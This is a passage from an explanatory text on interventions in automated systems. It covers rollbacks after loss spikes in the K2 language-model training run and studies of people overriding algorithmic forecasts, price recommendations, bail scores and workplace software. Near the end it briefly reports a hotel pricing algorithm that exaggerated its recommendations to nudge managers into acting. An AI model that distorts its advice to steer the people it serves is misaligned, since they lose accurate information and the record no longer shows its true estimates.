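A rollback to step 196,000 finally got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900 and then near step 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times. It continued only after a rollback to step 200,000.

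The monitor could keep restarting from the same checkpoint because it had no limit on such restarts. The K2 Team left out the limit on purpose, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could then decide how far to roll back. This division of labour is reasonable, since automatic restarts deal with most spikes and a person deals with those that recur. But more than forty restarts is a lot, and a rule that called an engineer after the fifth failure at the same place would have wasted less time while still leaving the decision to a person.

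The K2 Team found almost no warning signs that would let an engineer act before a spike. It examined the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the latest batch pushes the parameters to change. The odds of a spike were nearly twice as high when the norm had been unusually high in the last ten steps, but earlier values did not measurably improve the prediction. Even the high norm appears so late that it may be the start of the spike itself.

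### Does skipping data cure a spike?

Skipping a bad batch of text should solve the problem if the batch caused the spike, but if the model has already become unstable, another batch will probably set off the next one. Chen and colleagues note that the PaLM team replayed the same batches from different checkpoints and didn't get the spikes again, so the text alone can't have caused them.

The K2 run suggests that spikes depend on both the text and the state of the model. If each restart replayed the same text, the batches around step 199,540 usually set off a spike when the model started from step 199,500, but not after the rollback to step 196,000. Those batches probably triggered spikes only when the model was already vulnerable.

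Chen and colleagues tested batch skipping on a model with 162 million parameters, using an abnormally high learning rate to provoke loss spikes. Their software skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average. It also restored the optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to choose its next update) to its values from one or two steps earlier, but more spikes soon followed.

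The researchers then tried ignoring individual tokens. Leaving out the 0.2% with the highest loss removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well. In another test, the model's loss when predicting the rest of "Commandery" after "Command" was 610. When they replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7. They found no systematic pattern in which tokens and contexts caused problems, so a team couldn't simply filter them out before training.

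This is good evidence that skipping a batch doesn't repair an unstable model. But the test went back only one or two steps, whereas the K2 run needed rollbacks of roughly 500 and 3,500 steps. Skipping a batch after a deeper rollback might work better. Postponing the next spike may also be enough, because a training run only has to stay stable until it ends. The K2 run hit several bad stretches within about 1,000 steps and still finished.

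Postponement is less promising for what Chen and colleagues call time-bomb spikes. These build up slowly in a run that looks healthy, then the loss rises and doesn't recover. The problem lies in the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a token with a score of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a score of 0, and that ratio should stay the same if training pushes both scores up by 1,000.

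To save time and memory, most large runs do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a format that rounds numbers coarsely. Between 512 and 1,024, it can represent only multiples of 4. If two tokens have scores of 1,000 and 1,001, both scores become 1,000 and the tokens look equally likely. As the scores drift upwards, these rounding errors grow until training fails.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters and varied only the precision of the last layer. The models that used BF16 throughout this layer failed first. Models that stored its parameters more precisely but still calculated in BF16 failed later. Models that used the more precise FP32 format stayed stable in all five runs. Penalising large scores or using a different training algorithm for the last layer also prevented the failures.

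A short rollback would probably not help here, because the scores in a recent checkpoint would already be too large. But these were small models with very high learning rates, and Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not fully apply to large models under normal conditions. The K2 run's spikes also look different. Half of those that remained in the first phase of the final run lasted four steps or fewer.

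### Lowering the learning rate

A lower learning rate should make a run more stable, because each update is smaller. The K2 Team's previous model, K2-V2, used a rate that gradually declined, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. Most of the new models kept the rate at its peak. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the one most like K2-V2, only 52% of spikes came in the first 40%. The smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, was the only new model with a declining rate, and 91% of its spikes came early.

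The K2 Team suggests that the constant learning rate allowed spikes to continue late into training. That is plausible, but the smallest model differs from the others in more than its learning rate, so the comparison isn't a controlled test.

The largest model's later training, which mostly used lower learning rates, had three rollbacks in 57,000 steps. That is 5.3 per 100,000 steps, compared with 4.6 in the second phase of the main training. But the longest rollback went back only 1,249 steps, compared with 3,761 in that phase, and most of the spikes were tiny. The lower learning rates may have made the problems less severe without making rollbacks less frequent, although the training text and its length also changed.

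### What a published loss curve leaves out

A rollback leaves a training run with a discarded branch, which contains the spike, and a replacement branch, which leads to the final model. A loss curve that omits discarded branches makes the run look smoother than it was. For example, on one discarded branch of the K2 run, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. That branch ended at step 84,547. The run resumed from step 82,001, and the final curve shows nothing unusual around those steps.

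To count spikes on both histories, the K2 Team compares each loss $y_t$ with the median $m_t$ of recent losses:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from $m_t$, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z_t$ stays below 2 for three steps. This definition is much more sensitive than the monitor's restart rule. In one case the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, giving a $z_t$ of about 15, and training continued unaffected.

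| Largest model | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 210,000 steps | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 steps |
| Second phase, 240,000 steps | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 steps |

The final curve therefore contains 154 of 376 spikes, or 41%. The number of discarded spikes is a poor measure of how much computation the team lost, because every failed attempt at the same steps adds to the count. The restarts from step 200,500 alone may account for many of the first phase's 184 spikes.

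To calculate the loss, add up the number of steps that each restart or rollback rewound. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter and token, so the discarded computation is roughly

$$C_{\text{lost}} \approx 6NB\sum_i d_i$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters, $B$ is the number of tokens per step and $d_i$ is the number of steps rewound the $i$th time. The largest model's deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or 141 billion tokens. That is about $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 0.9% of its main training.

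Step counts alone can mislead when models differ in size. The K2 Team once rolled its 7-billion-parameter model back by 22,124 steps, about five times as many as in the largest model's rollback. But the 7-billion-parameter model is smaller and processes fewer tokens per step, so its rollback discarded about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, slightly fewer than the largest model's.

The summary figures for the largest model leave the total number of steps lost to rollbacks very uncertain. The K2 Team defines a rollback as a rewind of more than 250 steps, and the table gives the deepest one in each phase. The 40 rollbacks therefore discarded between 4% and 36% as many steps as the final path contains. Other researchers can calculate the exact share from the team's published training logs.

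Restarts from the latest checkpoint add to this total, but each one discards few steps. If the attempts from step 200,500 each ran for about 20 steps, forty of them discarded 27 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what the deepest rollback discarded. The formula also leaves out the time when processors do no useful work because the software is stopping the run and reloading the model. A full account of the computing time lost to interventions would therefore report processor hours as well as discarded steps.

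## Overriding forecasts and recommendations

When a manager overrides a sales forecast and the software keeps both numbers, the manager can later check which was closer to actual sales. Researchers have used such comparisons, and some less direct ones, to study overrides of demand forecasts, stocking and pricing recommendations, and bail recommendations. Most of these studies measure how good the resulting decision was, not how the override affected later retraining.

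### The value of an override

The value added by an override is the algorithm's error minus the error after the override. If $f$ is the algorithm's forecast, $h$ is the human's and $y$ is the actual outcome, then

$$V = |y - f| - |y - h|$$

A positive $V$ means that the override helped. Suppose the bread shop's model forecasts demand for 100 loaves on each of five days, the manager changes all five forecasts, and we know the true demand even on days when the shop sells out.

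| Day | Algorithm | Manager | Demand | Algorithm's error | Manager's error | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 100 | 105 | 98 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Wednesday | 100 | 94 | 103 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Thursday | 100 | 104 | 99 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Friday | 100 | 108 | 101 | 1 | 7 | −6 |
| Saturday | 100 | 140 | 150 | 50 | 10 | +40 |

Four of the five changes made the forecast worse, but the average value added is still 3.8 loaves because the manager knew about Saturday's street fair. If the manager had changed only Saturday's forecast, the average would have been 8. So a positive average doesn't mean that most of the overrides helped, or that the manager should keep making all of them.

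An override helps if it moves the forecast in the right direction by less than twice the algorithm's error. The model's forecast for Saturday was 50 loaves too low, so any increase below 100 would have helped. A change in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse. A manager who is sure of the direction but not the amount can therefore improve the forecast with a cautious change.

### Demand forecasts at four companies

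Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied over 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software produced a statistical forecast, which staff then reviewed and often changed.

Staff changed only 19% of the 66,068 forecasts counted in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind the article. The article's figure of 75% adjusted on average therefore can't be a share of all the forecasts. The three manufacturers changed 61% to 92% of theirs, but the retailer, which supplied most of the data, changed 8% to 14%. Its four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and couldn't have reviewed them all.

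The table shows what the changes did at the three manufacturers. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Direction of change | Forecasts changed | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Together, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the average error across all 7,405 changed forecasts would have fallen by about 9.3 points, more than twice as much. Fildes and Goodwin write that the improvement would have been over 20 points, but that figure appears to cover only the downward changes.

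The median error fell after upward changes, so a minority of very bad ones must have raised the average. The researchers' error measure also makes upward changes look worse, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount.

Even so, about a third of upward changes went in the wrong direction, and these raised the error by an average of 44 percentage points. Those that went in the right direction but too far raised it by 8 points, and those that didn't go far enough reduced it by 16. When staff made another upward change in the month after a wrong-way change, it was wrong again 43% of the time. This suggests that expecting sales promotions to work a month too early may not fully explain the errors. Fildes and Goodwin think the most likely cause is optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

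Large changes to forecasts went in the right direction more often than small ones. The shares were 74% for the larger half of upward changes and 55% for the smaller half, and 79% and 63% for downward changes. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people need good information before they risk a large change, whereas forecasters make many small changes only to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, before people get tired. Staff also found explanations for random movements in sales, which is how over-adjustment starts in a factory.

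At the retailer, upward changes doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that shelves wouldn't run empty, rather than the sales they expected. If a shop loses more from a missing loaf than from a stale one, it should order more than it expects to sell, even though this counts as a forecasting error. Value added is only meaningful if the person and the algorithm are estimating the same quantity. The retailer still had a problem, because it called these numbers "forecasts" and had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

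Later evidence from more companies supports the same conclusion. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones, while upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (2024), Fildes and Goodwin say that one reason people change a forecast is a large error in the previous one. Someone who reacts to every such error behaves like the funnel operator who moves the funnel after each miss.

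### Which car parts to stock

Nobody can observe how well a product would have sold in a store that didn't stock it. An experiment can address this problem by following overrides in some stores and ignoring them in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such an experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software flagged poorly performing products for removal, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer ignored the buyers' overrides in randomly selected stores.

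George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of the products were mature or in decline.

The buyers probably did better with new parts because they could get information that wasn't in the sales records. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them directly from the manufacturer. So the retailer has little sales history for these parts, but the manufacturer knows which ones are already selling. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

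FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes another study of a car-parts retailer, in which a few managers could override recommendations on what each store should stock. They overrode 48% of the recommendations for one category of product. They probably shouldn't have done so in 38% of all cases, or about four in five of the overrides.

Managers added more value with new products and those with volatile demand. However, they were only slightly more likely to make overrides for new products than for older ones. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to only about 50%.

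Pressure from store owners also affected the decisions. Managers overrode recommendations about equally often for company-owned and independent stores, but only 7% of the overrides for company stores were to stock less than the model recommended, compared with 37% for independent stores. Independent owners were more careful with their cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more parts. Managers often gave in to them and left out products that would probably have sold.

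Downward changes were better than upward ones in the demand forecasts, but here they made decisions worse. The direction of an override therefore isn't a reliable sign of its quality. A forecaster might lower a number based on information such as a cancelled order, but a manager might lower one only to please a store owner. The researchers suggest contracts that better align the two sides' interests, such as consignment, where the owner pays for a part only after selling it.

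### Price recommendations at Zara

Managers can override recommendations poorly even when their pay rewards the right result. The fashion retailer Zara paid its country managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, and gave them software that recommended clearance prices to maximise revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Yet *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed only 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% where franchises ran them.

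Before the software arrived, managers had cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to outlast the sales. Selling everything doesn't always bring in the most money. If a shop has 100 shirts and can sell 70 at €20 or all 100 at €12, it earns €1,400 at the higher price and €1,200 at the lower one. After the software arrived, managers kept acting on the weekly report, which showed how fast stock was selling. Each additional week a product would take to sell out raised the probability of an override by about one percentage point. Managers often cut a price that the software had recommended leaving alone.

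Managers also tried to reduce their workload. Under Zara's rules, once two groups of products had the same price, they had to share a price for the rest of the sales. Merging groups left fewer prices to set but ruled out some profitable combinations. In countries with Zara's own stores, managers overrode more often when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers were slightly more willing to leave the extra work to the software.

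Zara then changed what managers saw on screen. In 2011, the software began showing clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often franchises followed the recommendations. In 2012, Zara added each manager's result from the same week a year earlier, and the rate at which franchises followed the recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other countries. A manager who sees a score of 43 can't easily tell whether it is good, but can see that it is below last year's 47.

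Zara made each change for everyone at the same time, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. The franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations improved by 15.3 points, while those who had followed the most fell by 4.7. Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to move back towards the average. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study can't show how much of that came from the new display.

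### Bail decisions with missing outcomes

Measurement is harder in courts. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

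A fair comparison has to hold the release rate fixed, since a judge who releases more people may see more misconduct without being worse at predicting it. The value added by judge $j$ is therefore

$$V_j = A(R_j) - M_j$$

where $R_j$ is the share of defendants the judge releases and $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among them. $A(R_j)$ is the misconduct rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest risk scores.

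But nobody observes $A(R_j)$. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 8 of whom committed misconduct. The judge detained the other 10, so we can't know how they would have behaved. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 10% (8 of 80) to 22.5% (18 of 80), so the judge might be better or worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues applied such best and worst cases to their data and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

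To narrow this down, they used the fact that the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random:

1. Choose a risk score, and look only at defendants at or below it.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. Because of the rota, differences between judges don't come from differences between their defendants.
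3. Fit a line through the 62 judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone at or below the chosen score had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

The average judge's value added was −2.4 percentage points, meaning more misconduct than under the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate is more robust. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm. The results were also similar when they counted only new arrests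 or only missed court dates.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, compared with 15.9% among the people they did release. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to almost 15 cases per 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83% of defendants.

### What the better judges did

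To find out what separated good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The second group includes judges whose results were too uncertain to classify, so it isn't quite the same as the best 10%. On average, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

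The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict who was in the better group, but former police officers were less likely to be in it.

The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used private information, meaning facts the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's data alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The weaker judges would have done better by applying their own habits consistently, since the model of their decisions outperformed them.

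The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warning signs that predicted it better. They also set money bail more often, although the report had no information about what the defendant could pay. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for addiction. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

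The weaker judges also overreacted to rare events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. Usually, a different judge had originally released the person arrested for the violent crime.

The best judges show that a person can improve on this algorithm, but the court gave judges little opportunity to do so. They usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes.

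### When overrides help

Private information explains the best overrides in these studies, but people also need to know how much that information matters. The weaker judges read the same reports as the better ones, and the forecasters had access to sales colleagues and promotion plans. Judging how much a fact matters is easier when its effect is large and direct. A cancelled order for 500 boxes reduces demand by 500 boxes, while the effect of a new advertisement is harder to estimate from a salesperson's enthusiasm about it.

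A person is more likely to improve on an algorithm's forecast when the algorithm has little data. After two weeks of sales, even a rough tip from a supplier may predict demand for a brake pad better than the model does. Once the model has five years of sales, it can estimate demand fairly well, and a buyer's impression adds little. A buyer who was right to override the forecast in a product's first month may therefore be wrong to do so in its second year.

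Rare events are a special case of thin data, since the algorithm may have few or no examples to learn from. Sometimes the algorithm itself causes the event. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that automatic pricing raised to $23 million, and a failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have known they were wrong. The bail judges' reaction to violent crimes is different, because a rare event in one case was almost no help in predicting what the next defendant would do.

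Incentives are aligned when a person gains from the result the organisation wants. The car-parts managers had an incentive to keep independent store owners happy, and a bail judge may fear blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She interprets this as a change in the consequences judges face for certain decisions. That would make sense if a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the algorithm. Fear of blame could therefore make judges too cautious when they override, even if they predict misconduct well.

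### Do the averages justify a ban?

The findings that overrides reduce profit by 5.77% and that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm could support a complete ban on overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from hiring, where managers who often overrode the recommendations made worse hires. A ban would also save managers' time. The drug company in the forecasting study held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of its managers' time.

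This argument is strong for small changes to forecasts based on plenty of data. But a complete ban would prevent the good overrides too. Suppose new parts would have brought in a tenth of the car-parts retailer's profit under the algorithm alone. A 23% gain on these and a 5.77% loss overall would imply a loss of about 9% on the other parts. A ban would avoid the 5.77% loss. Allowing overrides only for new parts would also avoid it, and would raise total profit 2.3% above what the algorithm would earn alone.

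Averages from short studies can also miss the rare events for which overrides matter most. Suppose a manager's needless price changes cost a shop £100 a week, but once every two years the manager stops a pricing error that would have cost £20,000. Over two years, the needless changes cost £10,400, so the shop gains £9,600 from letting the manager intervene. A one-year study has an even chance of including the pricing error, and if it doesn't, overrides will seem only to lose money.

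Another option is to let only skilled people override. Skill does seem to last, since judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half reasonably well. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performed. A shop manager who makes 30 overrides a year would be even harder to assess. Most companies will therefore find it easier to restrict overrides by type of case, such as new products or announced promotions, than to work out which managers have good judgement.

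## Intervening in algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, rate, pay or dismiss workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms for most of these tasks. The practice has spread from taxi rides and food delivery to cleaning, care work and translation. Some of this software follows fixed rules. When the software learns from data, much of that data describes people who know the software is measuring them and may change their behaviour as a result.

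### Who can intervene

Managers, workers and the company's software staff can all intervene, but they want different things. A manager can keep an extra person at a packing station or raise an employee's rating. Managers are responsible for their team's output and have to get along with its members. A worker can decline a delivery or ignore a suggested route, usually to earn more, save time or avoid danger. Software staff can change the rules for many sites at once, and they tend to care more about overall results than about one team's problems on a given day.

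Workers usually have the least information about algorithmic management, even though they have the most to lose from it. Fairwork (2024) describes Aleah, an Amazon warehouse worker who doesn't really know how software calculates her pace target but knows that missing it can lead to disciplinary action. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), some platform workers say that ratings and bonuses pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that workers agree with the software.

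### Replacing managers' assignments in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested what happens when managers lose the power to assign work. Its legal analysts decide whether companies broke environmental rules, and the agency must drop any case that exceeds a legal time limit. In 2023, it hired dozens of temporary analysts to reduce a backlog and built an algorithm to distribute the cases:

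1. Shuffle each economic sector's cases at random and divide them evenly among its analysts.
2. Choose the most valuable set of cases that each analyst has time for.
3. Give each case a start date and a completion date.
4. Do this for 100 different shuffles, and keep the one that finishes the most cases by the end of the year.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report a preregistered experiment with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. A random draw gave 56 analysts the algorithm's lists. For the other 39, the agency erased the lists and let managers distribute the cases. A second treatment displayed the algorithm's suggested, nonbinding completion dates on randomly chosen cases.

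Analysts whose managers assigned the work finished 44.1% of their cases by 31 December, compared with 37.8% for analysts given the algorithm's lists. After adjusting for differences between analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5.0 percentage points and that suggested dates increased it by 4.4 points. Neither treatment had a clear effect on fines or appeals.

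Both main estimates are significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers reshuffled the treatment among analysts 1,000 times, about 7% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the lists' actual effect. The agency also withdrew 7 of the 46 lists meant for managers to fill but only 2 of the algorithm's 58, although the remaining groups were similar on every characteristic the researchers checked. But the researchers had predicted that the algorithm would increase timely completion, so they probably didn't search for the opposite result.

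The likely explanation is that managers knew which analysts could handle which cases. Experienced analysts were 15.3 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case under managers, but only 3.0 points more likely under the algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by about 9.5 points for complex cases and by less than one point for simple ones. The difference between those two effects is also uncertain, and experience by itself didn't predict whether an analyst finished on time, so better matching is a plausible but unproven cause.

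The experiment compared the managers with a weak algorithm. It had no data on how well people wrote or how they coped with deadlines, and the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts. The managers may also have done unusually well because they had fewer analysts than normal to think about. The experiment can't show how an algorithm would do if it learned from each analyst's results, or if managers could override its lists.

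Suggested dates raised timely completion by 5.3 points on the managers' lists and by 0.5 on the algorithm's. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that automation works better when it complements managers' judgement than when it replaces it. That may be right, but the difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error.

Replacing managers with algorithms can also help. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite an earlier study by Bai and colleagues, in which workers collecting items in an Alibaba warehouse thought algorithmic assignment was fairer than human assignment and became more productive. Who gets which task probably matters less in a warehouse than it does with legal cases.

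### Planning for workers' deviations

Software at Alibaba's warehouses also tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's presentation of the study, packers switched to a larger box in about three quarters of these cases, and deviations increased packing time by about 50%.

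Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, the worker may know that a soft toy will squash. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, for example because the items may fit only in a precise arrangement. The original algorithm optimized for full boxes and didn't account for how hard they were to pack.

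The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance, without forbidding workers from switching boxes. In a randomised experiment, this reduced the targeted packages' rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time by 4.5%.

The model was good at finding difficult packages, but under the original algorithm workers chose a larger box for only about 30% of even these. If the software prescribed larger boxes for all of them, it would waste space on many packages to prevent trouble with a few. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a minute's work relative to cardboard and lorry space.

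The plan that works best when workers always follow it can also be poor advice if they sometimes don't. Suppose plan A saves ten minutes if a packer follows it exactly and nothing otherwise, while plan B saves eight minutes if followed and six otherwise. If packers follow either plan 70% of the time, A saves an average of 7 minutes and B saves 7.4. A is better only if that rate is above 75%. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's general method for choosing advice that people may not follow. The method starts from a model of what people normally do and looks for recommendations that still work when people fall back on their habits.

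### Managers who avoid low ratings

A manager may override an algorithm because its answer is unpleasant rather than wrong. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee whose customer relationships had been scored by an algorithm. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports that about 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was technically flawed.

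An organisation could easily miss this. If half of the algorithm's ratings were low, managers would use the algorithm 51% of the time overall, and the organisation couldn't tell from that figure which ratings they avoided. To detect the bias, it has to calculate the override rate separately for high and low ratings.

Letting managers change the final score didn't make them more willing to use a low one. Managers were more willing when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, and 63% of them used a low score. The researchers attribute the increase to managers feeling that they understood the calculation. Zara's managers also followed their software's price recommendations more often after a change to what it showed them.

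Greater use of the algorithm doesn't guarantee fairer ratings. A manager who can choose the weights can use them to raise a favourite employee's rating, much as the car-parts managers adjusted stock to please store owners. The employee in the experiment was also imaginary, and managers would probably be even more reluctant to give a low rating to a real one who might lose a bonus.

### Staffing overrides at Amazon

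In 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents and messages about software that determines where warehouse employees should work. One system calculates staffing plans, and another recommends moving people between areas. Some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch the system off. Newmoney's *Amazon* quotes one manager who wrote, soon after a pilot began, "please turn it off now and I'll explain later." Minutes later, a product manager agreed to temporarily stop enforcing the software's decisions.

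According to El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, managers complained that the software removed staff after brief dips in the number of packages, though work could pick up within minutes. If so, the software was over-adjusting, and the managers were right to hold staffing steady.

They also complained that it treated workers as interchangeable. One asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man was better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. Peru's managers seem to have used similar knowledge about their analysts. But a manager who assigns work by age or sex may be discriminating, so a company should record the reasons for such overrides.

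Amazon planned to enforce its algorithm's staffing recommendations more strictly. It claimed in one document that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly true, since nobody sees how the recommended staffing would have worked when it isn't used. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts only, much as the car-parts retailer ignored its buyers' overrides in only some stores.

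Amazon disputes the report's main claim. It told Business Insider that it was testing the technology at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the documents described early observations. The press accounts offer some evidence of why managers overrode the software, but they don't establish how often managers did so or whether it helped.

### Workarounds and misleading data

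Some managers got around the software without openly overriding it. Amazon acknowledged in documents that some sites kept too many staff and edited time records to hide the extra hours, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. If a staffing system learns from those records, the edits can distort what it learns.

Suppose the software assigns 10 people to sort 2,400 packages. The manager doubts that this is enough, so he or she keeps 12 and records the extra two as working in another area. The 12 people sort 200 packages each, but the records show 10 people sorting 240 each, so 10 people appear to be enough. When another manager follows the same plan, 10 people sort 2,000 packages and leave 400 behind. The other area also looks less productive than it is, because its records include two people who weren't there.

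Industrial controllers rarely have this problem. At the polymer plant, a gallon of catalyst had the same effect on viscosity whether an operator or the formula had chosen it. Feeding the valve's actual setting back to a controller prevents windup because the measurement is accurate. In a warehouse, a manager who disagrees with the software may also be able to edit the record it learns from. Stricter enforcement could make the data less accurate, since a manager who can't openly keep 12 people has more reason to hide two of them.

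People also respond to one another. Meng Liu and colleagues conducted a field study of ride-hailing drivers who received software recommendations on where to find passengers, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also summarises. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it conflicted with their own experience of that place at that time of day, or with what other drivers were doing. One driver's decision to ignore the advice can therefore lead others to ignore it too, whereas the funnel's random rolls don't affect each other. A driver may also be right to ignore good information, because if a hundred drivers all go to the same stadium, many will leave without a passenger.

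Software can also adapt to people's habits. The same introduction describes a study of hotels whose managers often left prices unchanged because updating them took effort. The pricing algorithm exaggerated its recommendations to encourage more frequent updates. This could backfire if managers learned to give the recommendations less weight. A record of the recommendations would also no longer show the prices the software had calculated to be best.

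### The EU Platform Work Directive

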